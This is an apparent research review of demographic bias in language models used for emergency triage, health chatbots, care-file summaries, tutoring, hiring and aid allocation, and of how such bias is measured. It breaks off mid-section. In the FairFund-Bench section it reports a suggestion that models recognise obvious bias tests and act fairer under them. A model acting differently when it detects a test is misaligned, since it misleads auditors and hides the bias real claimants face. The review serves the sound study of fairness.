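Some of these differences might be justified. A homeless man with an infected wound may have nowhere to keep it clean, so a doctor could reasonably admit him and send home a patient with the same wound who can wash it there. His housing matters much less to the treatment of a sprained wrist. The higher average rate of depression among gay people hardly justifies a psychiatric assessment for a gay man with a kidney stone. The useful test is whether the label adds information about this patient's needs that is not already in the case notes. UCSF CODEX reports that the differences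 did not match what doctors would recommend, and that better prompting reduced the bias in 67 per cent of GPT-4o's cases.

Other models have shown similar patterns. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found, for example, that Qwen estimated women's need for pain medication as lower than men's. A review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 93.7 per cent of the studies that tested for gender bias detected it. That percentage includes studies that found even a small bias, and researchers who find none may be less likely to publish.

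### Women and men in the emergency queue

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested newer models on cases drawn from real emergency records at a Boston hospital. The models rated each patient on a five-level scale that American nurses use, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They invented the names, since the records contain none, and left out complaints such as pregnancy or prostate trouble, where swapping the gender would make no medical sense.

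A pair "flips" if its two versions get different urgency levels. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 12.0 per cent of pairs flipped, and flips that rated the woman as less urgent were 2.15 times as common as flips that rated the man as less urgent. This means 8.2 per cent of pairs flipped against the woman and 3.8 per cent against the man, a net disadvantage to women of 4.4 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for all five models. An asterisk marks a ratio that chance could explain. The last column gives the share of pairs that flipped after the researchers deleted the patient's name, age and gender.

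| Model | Pairs that flipped | Flips against women per flip against men | Net disadvantage to women, in points | Flipped with identity deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11* | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92* | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

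Young and Matthews treat any flip rate above 5 per cent as a sign that a model is sensitive to gender. The last column casts doubt on this, because once the name, age and gender are removed, the two versions of a case should be almost word for word the same, so most of the remaining flips must be random. Nemotron changed its answer in nearly two thirds of these pairs. With the identity left in, its flip rate was 43.8 per cent, the highest of the five models, but this is better evidence of how erratic the model is than of how it treats women.

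Gemini changed only 0.4 per cent of its answers when the researchers ran 500 cases through it twice, so nearly all of its flips must be responses to the name or the gender. DeepSeek flipped as often without the identity as with it, but its flips fell on women more than twice as often as on men. Random flips should fall evenly on both sexes, so the direction of DeepSeek's flips is better evidence of bias than their number.

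Comparing DeepSeek's ratings with real patients' outcomes showed little of its bias. Among patients the model assigned to the same level, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by only 1.3 percentage points. A hospital that checked only such group figures would probably have approved the model.

An instruction to ignore demographics barely changed DeepSeek's ratio, which went from 2.15 to 2.12, and it roughly tripled the flips from Mistral's model and nearly quadrupled those from GPT-4.1 Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's agreement with the nurses. Gemini's agreement fell from 0.598 to 0.006, where 0 is chance, a drop so large that it would be worth checking whether the software extracted the answers correctly. Deleting the identity worked very well for Gemini and lowered its agreement only a little, but a hospital would want to keep the patient's age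 because it matters in triage.

All five models also assigned level 1 too rarely, regardless of the patient's gender. Gemini assigned it to 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with the nurses' 16.8 per cent, and moved 78 per cent of the nurses' level-1 patients down to level 2. For the sickest patients of either sex, this matters more than the net gender gap. The nurses' levels are an imperfect standard, because if a nurse underrates women's pain, a model that does the same will look accurate.

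### The patient's tone

Several models' answers change more with how a patient describes a complaint than with the patient's gender. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases, some of them posts from an online forum where doctors answer questions. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, while others made the patient sound more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious. Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The researchers took the majority view of three doctors who had read the original case as the correct answer.

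On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7 per cent of the time and the doctors 90.5 per cent. When the patient wrote in the emotional style, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. MedGemma, a medical model, was the steadiest and never lost more than 3.6 points, but a clinic comparing the models only by their accuracy on the original cases would have ranked it last.

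A rewrite can change the medical content as well as the tone, because a patient who sounds frantic may be sicker. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation had stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2, while the doctors gained 0.8.

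This is a good way to separate justified changes from unjustified ones, but the doctors' figure is a poor benchmark. The researchers chose these cases because the doctors' majority answer hadn't changed, so the doctors were bound to look steady. The result shows that models change their advice in cases where doctors as a group do not, but it doesn't show how much steadier doctors are in general, though *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or style varied.

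A model that gives anxious writers worse advice is unreliable, but it is biased against a social group only if that group writes anxiously more often than others. This seems likely for people who are writing in a second language or have little practice talking to doctors. A hospital could check this with its own patients' messages, since GPT-4o's rewrites only imitate how people write.

### A health chatbot for the public

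In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which tells people how urgently they need care. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Mount Sinai researchers tested the tool in January on 60 invented cases, each under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether someone downplayed the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of urgency for each case.

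The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports no significant effect of race or gender. In cases that needed prompt care, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 17.0 per cent of answers to Black patients and 14.3 per cent of answers to White patients. The rates were also 17.0 per cent for women and 14.3 per cent for men.

The study is too small to show that the chatbot treats everyone alike. Each percentage is based on 112 answers, so the comparison is between 19 mistakes and 16. Race could plausibly multiply the odds of a mistake for Black patients by anywhere from about 0.5 to 7.5. The study could easily have missed a gap that would affect thousands of people a day among 40 million users.

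In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 per cent of answers when the symptoms were played down, up from 3.3 per cent. People who have learned not to make a fuss, or whose relatives tell them it's nothing, may therefore get different advice for the same symptoms. If playing down symptoms is more common in some groups, a chatbot will treat those groups differently even if it ignores race and gender.

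The most widely reported result, that the chatbot underrated more than half of emergencies, comes from only 64 answers about a worsening asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. Most of the errors were about asthma. The chatbot did not underrate any emergencies in 128 further answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta.

### Case notes about older people

Software can also affect care by summarising people's records. Social workers in Britain have started to use language models for long case files, and whoever decides how much help a person gets may read only the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias using real records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a male and a female version of each record and had four models summarise both. He left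 out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation described.

Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma, from the same year, showed clear ones. Gemma's summaries of men emphasized physical and mental health problems more and described them more directly, while its summaries of women more often downplayed their needs. Because councils allocate care according to need, a woman could get fewer hours of help than a man with the same record.

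Rickman also measured sentiment and found that Gemma's summaries of men were more negative. This probably harms women, because a bleak description in a needs assessment helps a person get help. An auditor who looked only at the sentiment score would conclude that the model was biased against men. Proxy metrics can therefore be misleading about who is harmed if auditors don't consider how readers will use the text. Rickman discarded one of his three sentiment tools because it scored records differently when only the person's gender changed.

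Both models were small and are now old. Llama 3 had also tidied all the records and swapped the genders before the test, so it was summarising text partly in its own wording, which may have helped it. Rickman compared summaries and did not measure hours of care. A manager with 40 files to get through may be more likely to rely on a weak summary than an experienced social worker who knows the woman.

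### When the system understands some people less well

All of these experiments varied the patient's identity or way of speaking and checked whether the advice changed. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* tested comprehension instead, by asking models from 2023 and earlier to rewrite sentences between African American Language and the English that American schools teach. The models had more trouble interpreting and producing African American Language than the school English. For example, ChatGPT turned "Since RED gone" into "Since Red left". "Gone" can mean dead, which "left" usually doesn't, so a counselling chatbot that made the same mistake could overlook a bereavement.

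One likely cause is a shortage of examples in the training data. The paper cites an estimate that only 0.07 per cent of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text used to train models, reflect African American Language.

Poor comprehension leads to allocational harm when people base decisions on a system's errors. For example, a clinic might take notes with speech recognition that gets nearly twice as many words wrong for Black patients as for white ones, the gap that Shelby and colleagues cite. If the system mistranscribes "numb" in a Black patient's account of her symptoms, the doctor who reads the note may not order a scan. An audit of the clinic's scan policy would not reveal the problem, because the clinic applies the same policy to everyone. The doctor can prevent the loss by asking the patient to repeat herself, but the patient has still received worse service.

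A user's stated identity can also lower the quality of an answer when the question is worded identically. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions after a line such as "I am" followed by one of 18 identities. Accuracy differed between identities by up to 3.8 per cent. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether an answer was true, and it scored 86 to 87 per cent for every identity.

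Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the same knowledge whoever is asking, and that the user's identity affects only which answer it gives. This is not certain, because the classifier could be detecting information that the model never uses. But if they are right, developers could reduce the problem without retraining the model.

### Simpler lessons for some pupils

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot as a maths tutor, and a girl asking about fractions mentions that she arrived from Somalia last year. If the tutor uses shorter sentences and explains the word "denominator", she may follow a lesson she would otherwise not have understood. But if it also drops the harder problems, it changes what she can learn.

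The same simplification can help one pupil and limit another. Suppose the full lesson covers ten topics and the simplified one covers six. A pupil who would have understood three topics in the full lesson might understand five in the simplified one. A pupil who would have understood nine can now learn at most six, and she won't know that she missed anything. If the exam covers all ten, her teacher will see a low mark and may put her in a lower set, where the material is even simpler.

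The girl's answers so far are a much better guide to the right level of difficulty than where she comes from. A tutor that simplifies the work because she has just failed three problems can make it harder again when she solves the next three, but a tutor that simplifies it because of her origin has no such reason to stop.

Giving a teenager a simpler explanation may be good teaching. Tests with a single right answer, such as multiple-choice questions, help to separate such changes of level from a loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues gave three models one such test on academic subjects. The scores for the 18 identities differed from the average by a mean of about 0.35 points for Llama 3.3 and 4.5 points for gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model. They also cite Weissburg and colleagues (2025) among studies that found models treating demographic groups differently in practical tasks, such as allocating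 resources or preparing material.

One proposed remedy would suit an AI tutor. The software removes any mention of identity that doesn't affect the answer, and the model answers the neutral question. The software may then adjust the tone or level of explanation, and it checks that the content still matches the neutral answer. Removing mentions of identity cut the differences between identities by 77 per cent on average. Just telling the models to disregard identity was unreliable, and it made the differences 32 per cent larger on a test of refusing dangerous requests. For a tutor, the software would also have to check that the adjusted answer covers the same topics, because a lesson can be accurate but omit difficult material.

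Automated essay assessment can treat students unequally in both marks and feedback. Identical essays should get the same marks, regardless of who wrote them. The wording of the feedback can reasonably differ, but it should point out the same mistakes. If one student's feedback points out that her second argument contradicts her first, while the other's only praises her personal voice, the second student doesn't learn what to correct. An auditor should therefore count the errors that the feedback points out. A sentiment score would be misleading here, as it would have been for Gemma's summaries, because the empty praise would score higher.

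### Users who leave

Sheng and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot that responds more negatively to topics about one ethnicity, which discourages students of that ethnicity from using it. When those students stop using it, the developers lose questions and corrections that could have helped improve it. Sheng and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, using two terms from Hashimoto and colleagues (2018). Representation disparity means that a system improves most for the groups who supply the most data, as when a translation service gets better mainly in widely used languages. Disparity amplification means that people the system serves poorly stop using it, which leaves it with even less data about them.

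A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that ten new users from each of two groups try the chatbot every month. In group A, 90 per cent of users come back the following month, and in group B, whom the chatbot serves less well, 70 per cent do. If *r* is the share who come back, then

users next month = *r* × users this month + 10

The number of users stops changing when ten people leave for the ten who arrive, so (1 − *r*) × users = 10. Group A therefore settles at 10 / 0.1 = 100 users and group B at 10 / 0.3, or about 33.

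| Month | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 17 |
| 5 | 41 | 28 |
| 10 | 65 | 32 |
| 20 | 88 | 33 |
| Long run | 100 | 33 |

Half of all newcomers belong to group B, but eventually only a quarter of users do, so perhaps a quarter of the feedback comes from them. The developers could easily miss the problem. Once the numbers have settled, each group loses ten users a month, so a count of departures looks even. Meanwhile, the overall share of users who come back has risen from 80 per cent in the first month to 85 per cent because dissatisfied users have left, although the service has not improved for anyone.

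The gap levels off here because the two retention rates are fixed. Amplification begins when the rates respond to the data. If the developers improve the chatbot for the users they have, retention might rise to 92 per cent in group A and fall to 60 per cent in group B. The groups would then settle at 125 and 25 users, and group B's share would drop from a quarter to a sixth. It is unclear how strong this effect is in real products. Sheng and colleagues warn of the loop but do not measure it, and a developer whose model learned mostly from web text depends less on user feedback than the calculation assumes.

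The loop also depends on users being free to leave. A patient can't opt out of the software that ranks the emergency queue, and a pupil can't easily drop the tutor her school has chosen. These users often have to stay even when the service is bad, so developers keep receiving their data, which helps if they look at it.

Sheng and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting data and feedback from the people a system has excluded, and finding out what those communities want from it. Advertising to them would be a poor substitute. If it doubled the number of newcomers to group B, the group would grow from 33 to 67, but 20 people a month would leave disappointed instead of 10.

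### Compared with whom?

Human clinicians are biased too. Young and Matthews cite research in which Black patients got less urgent triage scores and longer waits than comparable White patients, and in which staff more often attributed women's pain to psychological causes. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* comes closest to directly comparing human and model bias. It trained four language models on real emergency department data and then changed the patient's sex in the notes. If such models learn to imitate the staff, any bias they show is an estimate of the staff's bias.

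That study covered more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, according to Young and Matthews, and the same presentation got a less urgent score about 2.1 per cent more often when the patient was a woman. If this means percentage points, DeepSeek's bias against women was about twice as large and Gemini's was slightly smaller. The hospitals and methods differ too much to rank them precisely, but the comparison suggests that some models would make an emergency department less fair and others would leave it about the same. Bias also varies from nurse to nurse, so a patient may see a fairer one on the next shift, whereas a hospital that installs one model applies the same bias to every patient.

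Many people who ask a chatbot about their health or homework have no doctor or teacher to ask. Even a biased chatbot can help them, and it can narrow the gap between groups. In a hypothetical case, 100 people from each of two groups need urgent care. Without advice, 60 from the first group and 45 from the second would seek it in time. With a chatbot that works slightly less well for the second group, 85 and 80 would. Both groups benefit and the gap shrinks from 15 people to five, although a paired audit would correctly identify the chatbot as biased. If the same chatbot replaced a telephone line whose nurses would have sent 95 people from each group to care in time, both groups would be worse off and a new gap of five people would appear.

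Unequal treatment becomes more likely when institutions choose who is served by a person and who by software. If a health service keeps nurses on the phones in rich districts and gives poor districts a chatbot, the poor districts get a worse service even if the chatbot is unbiased. The same applies to a school that hires tutors for its strongest pupils and leaves the rest with software.

Gourabathina and colleagues found that the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did. These recommendations can also harm people who never asked for advice. Each needless visit takes up an appointment, and the remaining ones are hardest to get for patients who can't easily take time off work or travel to another clinic.

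The case for summarising software is stronger, because social workers spend much of their time on paperwork and sometimes miss important facts in files that go back decades. Rickman notes that people have come to avoidable harm because of such missed facts. His results also suggest that a council could have saved time without accepting bias by choosing Llama 3 over Gemma, provided that someone had first tested both on the council's own records.

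## How unequal allocation is measured

A council that tests two models on its own case files still has to choose what to measure. A model's score, rating or summary is a prediction about one person. People or software then use many such predictions to decide who gets interviews, hospital beds or hours of care. When there isn't enough for everyone, a difference in predictions can fail to produce a similar difference in decisions. Suppose a model scores the 400 people who applied for the job at the housing office, and the office interviews the ten with the highest scores. The person in eleventh place doesn't get an interview, even if she scored only a tenth of a point less than the person in tenth. Someone in 300th place could gain 30 points, which would raise her group's average, and still rank far below the top ten.

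### Four ways to measure a gap

An employer can interview three people from two groups of four applicants. Group A's scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and everyone in group B scores 0.7.

The average score gap is group A's mean score minus group B's. Both means are 0.7, so the gap is zero.

The selection gap, which Gao and colleagues used in their hiring audit, compares the shares of each group that get a place. Group A takes all three:

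3/4 − 0/4 = 0.75

The two measures give different results because of the applicant who scored 0.1. Her score cancels out the other three applicants' lead in the average, but those three still get interviews.

Rank-biserial correlation, for which Edward Cureton published a formula in *Rank-Biserial Correlation* (1956), uses only the order of the scores. To calculate it, compare every applicant in group A with every applicant in group B, which makes 16 pairs. A pair is favourable if the applicant from group A has the higher score and unfavourable if the applicant from group B does. The measure is the share of favourable pairs minus the share of unfavourable ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. Here the three high scorers each beat all four people in group B, and the low scorer loses to all four:

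12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5

The equal opportunity gap is the selection gap among qualified applicants. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for another job, and six of the women and three of the men are qualified. The employer interviews four of the qualified women and two of the qualified men. The selection gap is 4/10 − 2/10, or 0.2 in the women's favour. The equal opportunity gap is 4/6 − 2/3, which is zero, because qualified women and qualified men had the same chance of an interview. This is the better measure if the employer can judge fairly who is qualified. If the employer relies on old appraisals by managers who underrated women, some qualified women drop out of the calculation, and the gap may look smaller than it is.

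### When the ranking looks even

Rank-biserial correlation reflected the unequal outcome in the first example, but it can be zero even when the outcome is unequal. Suppose group A scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and group B scores 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4. Both groups average 0.5. The top two in group A outscore everyone in group B, and the bottom two score below everyone in group B. Group A therefore wins eight of the 16 pairings between the groups and loses the other eight, so the rank-biserial correlation is 8/16 − 8/16, or zero. But if the employer selects the two highest scorers, both come from group A, and the selection gap is 2/4 − 0/4, or 0.5.

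The table gives the selection gap in both examples for every possible number of places. A positive number means that group A does better.

| Places | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second example, group A's advantage when places are scarce exactly cancels its disadvantage when they are plentiful. This can happen with any set of scores, because rank-biserial correlation always equals twice the average of the selection gaps in a column like these. It therefore summarises every shortlist the employer could have drawn up rather than the one actually used.

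*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) describes the same weakness in fairness tests based on the area under the curve, or AUC. This common measure, which also counts pairs, is the chance that a random member of one set of people outscores a random member of another, with ties counting as half. In the paper's example, a bank has to choose a scoring system before it knows how cautious it will be. Two groups of creditworthy customers can have the same AUC even though, at a strict cut-off, the bank would approve far more people from one group than from the other. The paper proposes requiring similar error rates at the cut-offs the bank might use. An auditor who knows roughly how many places there will be can more simply calculate the selection gap for each number in that range.

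### Ten models and simulated shortlists

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the scores models actually give. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten language models screen résumés for four jobs and grade English essays on two topics. A résumé's score was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked if the candidate was a good fit. An essay's score was a mark from 1 to 5, weighted by the model's probabilities.

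The researchers then simulated 1,800 rounds of decisions with résumés and 1,200 with essays. Each résumé pool held eight candidates, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and the one to five with the highest scores got a place. Each essay pool held ten essays, by native English speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories. The researchers checked how closely each measure of bias correlated with the gaps in who got a place. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The two middle rows are for measures of how far apart the groups' whole score distributions are.

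| Measure | Résumés, selection gap | Résumés, equal opportunity gap | Essays, selection gap | Essays, equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the gap in average scores barely predicted who got the places, and increasing the number of places from one to five hardly helped. This is probably because most résumés scored near the top and a few scored far below, as in group A in the first example, so those low scores could move the average without changing the shortlist. Essay marks were more evenly spread, and for them the gap in averages predicted who got the places nearly as well as rank-biserial correlation did.

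The wrong measure could also lead an employer to choose the wrong model. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness, every measure except rank-biserial correlation tended to place more biased models too high. The same measures underestimated how badly White women fared in résumé screening.

The test favours rank-biserial correlation because the simulation itself chose candidates by rank, and it doesn't show that the measure predicts whom a manager would hire. The simulation also chose up to five people from pools of only eight. When ten are chosen from 400, only the top of the ranking counts, and a ranking that is even overall can hide a large gap there. The models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current models distribute their scores.

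Small pools can hide bias in real audits too. If a shortlist has room for every applicant, they all make it whatever the name on the résumé, and any measure based on who gets a place will show no bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) suggests that auditing software should warn users when a pool is too small for the results to be informative.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

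The form of the question mattered in Roy and colleagues' hiring tests, and it can even reverse the direction of a gap. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, using names to signal the claimants' race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants were also slightly ahead. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White ones, and Black and White claimants were about even. These gaps are tiny, but the change of direction helps explain why audits of the same model disagree.

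In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the claimants different stories, with each story assigned equally often to every group. The average gap between White claimants and others rose from $36 to $121.

Lukk suggests that the models may recognise an obvious test of bias, but they may also give equal shares because that is the right answer to identical requests. Some of the rise may be noise. Different stories give a model more reasons to vary the amounts, and random differences don't cancel out because the figure averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction. But if Lukk is right, paired audits with otherwise identical applicants understate the bias that real applicants would face.

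The claimants' stories affected the amounts much more than their names did. The models gave $469 more on average to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, for instance by quitting a job. A paired audit holds the story constant, so it can't detect a gap that arises because members of one group more often have, or mention, the kind of history that lowers the amount models give.

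### Names, dialect and other cues

Most audits signal a person's group in only one way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of signal matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for health, salary or legal advice in situations where the right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They signalled race with a first name in the chatbot's memory, a rewrite of the question in African American English, an earlier conversation by a Black or White user, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

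For every question, the researchers measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from its answer without a cue, then compared the pattern of shifts across questions. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled by the same type of cue, but at only about 0.66 between users of the same race signalled by different types of cue. Switching from a name to a dialect changed the pattern of advice more than switching from a Black name to a White one.

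Two groups can get unequal advice even when the correlation is 0.98. If every Black user got advice to ask for $1,000 less than a White user, the shifts would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another an advantage for White users, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction for the racial gap than the majority of cues did in 32.4 per cent of cases, and for the gender gap in 22.6 per cent.

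Audits that use names alone, such as Gao and colleagues' test of 14 models as employers, can miss bias even when their results are consistent. Three lists with few names in common produced almost the same shifts. Names also rarely went against the majority of cues, though three of the cues compared were name lists, so they probably helped to form that majority. Yet when GPT-5.2 was asked to guess the race of users with typically Black names, it answered "Black" in only 9 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the list. When the prompt stated the user's race, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. A small gap between names may therefore mean that a model treats the groups alike, or just that it doesn't connect the names with race.

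A model can treat someone differently without identifying her race. OLMo 2, an open model, never classified people writing in African American English as Black, yet it had the largest gaps between that dialect and standard English. Audits that vary names are still worth doing for résumé software, because résumés include names. They provide much weaker evidence about how a housing chatbot treats a tenant who writes in dialect and never gives her name.

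*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models and found correlations of between 0.91 and 0.96. This need not contradict the first study of cues, because the correlations are between the models' answers, not between the shifts each cue caused. Suppose a model recommends a salary of about $300,000 for a surgeon and $30,000 for a cashier. One cue adds $1,000 to the surgeon's figure and takes $1,000 off the cashier's, while another does the reverse. The answers under the two cues are almost identical, so they correlate strongly even though the cues had opposite effects.

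Weeber and colleagues support the first study on whether groups get different answers. They ran 24 comparisons for each identity cue, covering gender, race and age in eight kinds of task. Names in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, produced a statistically significant difference in one comparison, earlier conversations by real people in nine, and a statement of identity in the user's message in 20. An auditor who used only names would have found almost no differences, while one who used only stated identities, as some clinical audits do, would have found them in most comparisons. With more than ten million answers, though, even a very small difference can be significant.

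In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured how much advice differs between groups when the only cue to a user's group is an earlier conversation. The largest significant gap between groups in salary advice was about $571, but the advice could differ by up to $20,000 between conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. A group can still get worse advice if its members more often raise the topics that lead to it.

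Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really give and reporting the result for each. Averaging the results would be a mistake because gaps in opposite directions would cancel out, which is also how rank-biserial correlation can fail.

### What only deployment data can show

Even a careful test uses invented applicants or replays old cases, so it can't show who applies in practice, where an employer sets the cut-off, how often staff overrule the software or who gets the job.

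In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software isn't a language model, but auditors of language models face the same measurement problems.

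American regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from White applicants. The first rate is 90 per cent of the second, so the software passes overall. But people apply for particular jobs, and when the researchers examined each position with enough data separately, 10.6 per cent of these positions failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the positions that failed. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to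 tell auditors to merge data from several employers, which would hide gaps like these.

The records also cover people's applications across employers, so they can reveal a loss that no single employer would notice. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation from the software. That is more than would be expected if the ten results were independent.

About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, but some employers sorted applicants into three or five bands instead. The researchers also could not find out whom the employers hired.

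In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied how recruiters use a system's advice, with 27 months of data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters look for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. For each vacancy, software suggests 100 people, and the recruiter can check the list or skip it before searching the database. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom the recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so 1 would be parity. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they checked it. It would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top picks.

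This is more encouraging than Wilson, Sim and colleagues' experiment, in which people mostly followed biased recommendations. One reason may be that the Danish recruiters could search for someone else, while the people in the experiment could not. On the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, so the recruiters clearly changed the outcome. It is less clear that seeing the list made them fairer. They chose when to check it, often according to how difficult the vacancy looked, so the vacancies where they checked it may differ from those where they didn't. The ratio also compares all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupations, so a figure below 1 doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment.

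Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account. As a result, Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. Removing such information can protect applicants from biased recruiters, but it also makes the bias harder to measure. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs.

The information needed to measure allocational harm is usually split among several parties. A vendor has the scores, an employer knows its cut-off and whom it hired, and often neither has a record of the applicants' race. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company agreed. The company had no power to veto the results, but the researchers worry that publishing them will make other vendors less willing to share. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already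 does for very large online platforms.

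## False information that reaches some groups more than others

Sheng and colleagues classify misinformation as a vulnerability harm. It counts as bias only if it reaches or misleads some groups more than others. An auditor can count the interviews or hospital beds each group receives, but no office records who believed a false statement.

False information from a chatbot can harm some groups more than others in several ways. Suppose web forums repeat a rumour that claiming rent benefit ends a refugee's right to stay. A housing chatbot trained on those forums may pass the rumour on to every tenant who asks, but only refugees will give up their benefit because of it. The chatbot may also answer accurately in English but badly in Somali. It may give a Somali tenant a worse answer in English after she mentions where she comes from. Or it may refuse to tell her something it tells her neighbour,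 and she may then get a false answer from someone else.

### Conspiracy theories in GPT-2

*Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (Levy, Saxon and Wang, 2021) is an early study of falsehoods learned in training. The researchers gave GPT-2 neutral openings, such as "The Earth is", on 17 topics that attract conspiracy theories, and had it write 20 continuations for each topic. Seven paid workers judged each text, and the researchers checked the ones that most workers had marked. A text counted only if it presented a conspiracy theory as true.

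Lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, generally produced more conspiracy theories. For topics such as the Holocaust, 9/11 and the moon landing, the falsehoods were evidently among GPT-2's most probable continuations, not just random errors. Levy and colleagues recommended adding randomness, even if it made the text somewhat less coherent.

GPT-2 was small and had no post-training, so its error rates are now only of historical interest. The study also doesn't compare readers. Holocaust denial demeans Jews no matter who reads it, but researchers would need evidence of who receives or believes such text to show that it leaves one group more vulnerable than another.

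### Four invented users

The best-known evidence that chatbots misinform some users more than others is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). They presented it at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT News' *Study*, but the models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, date from 2024 or earlier.

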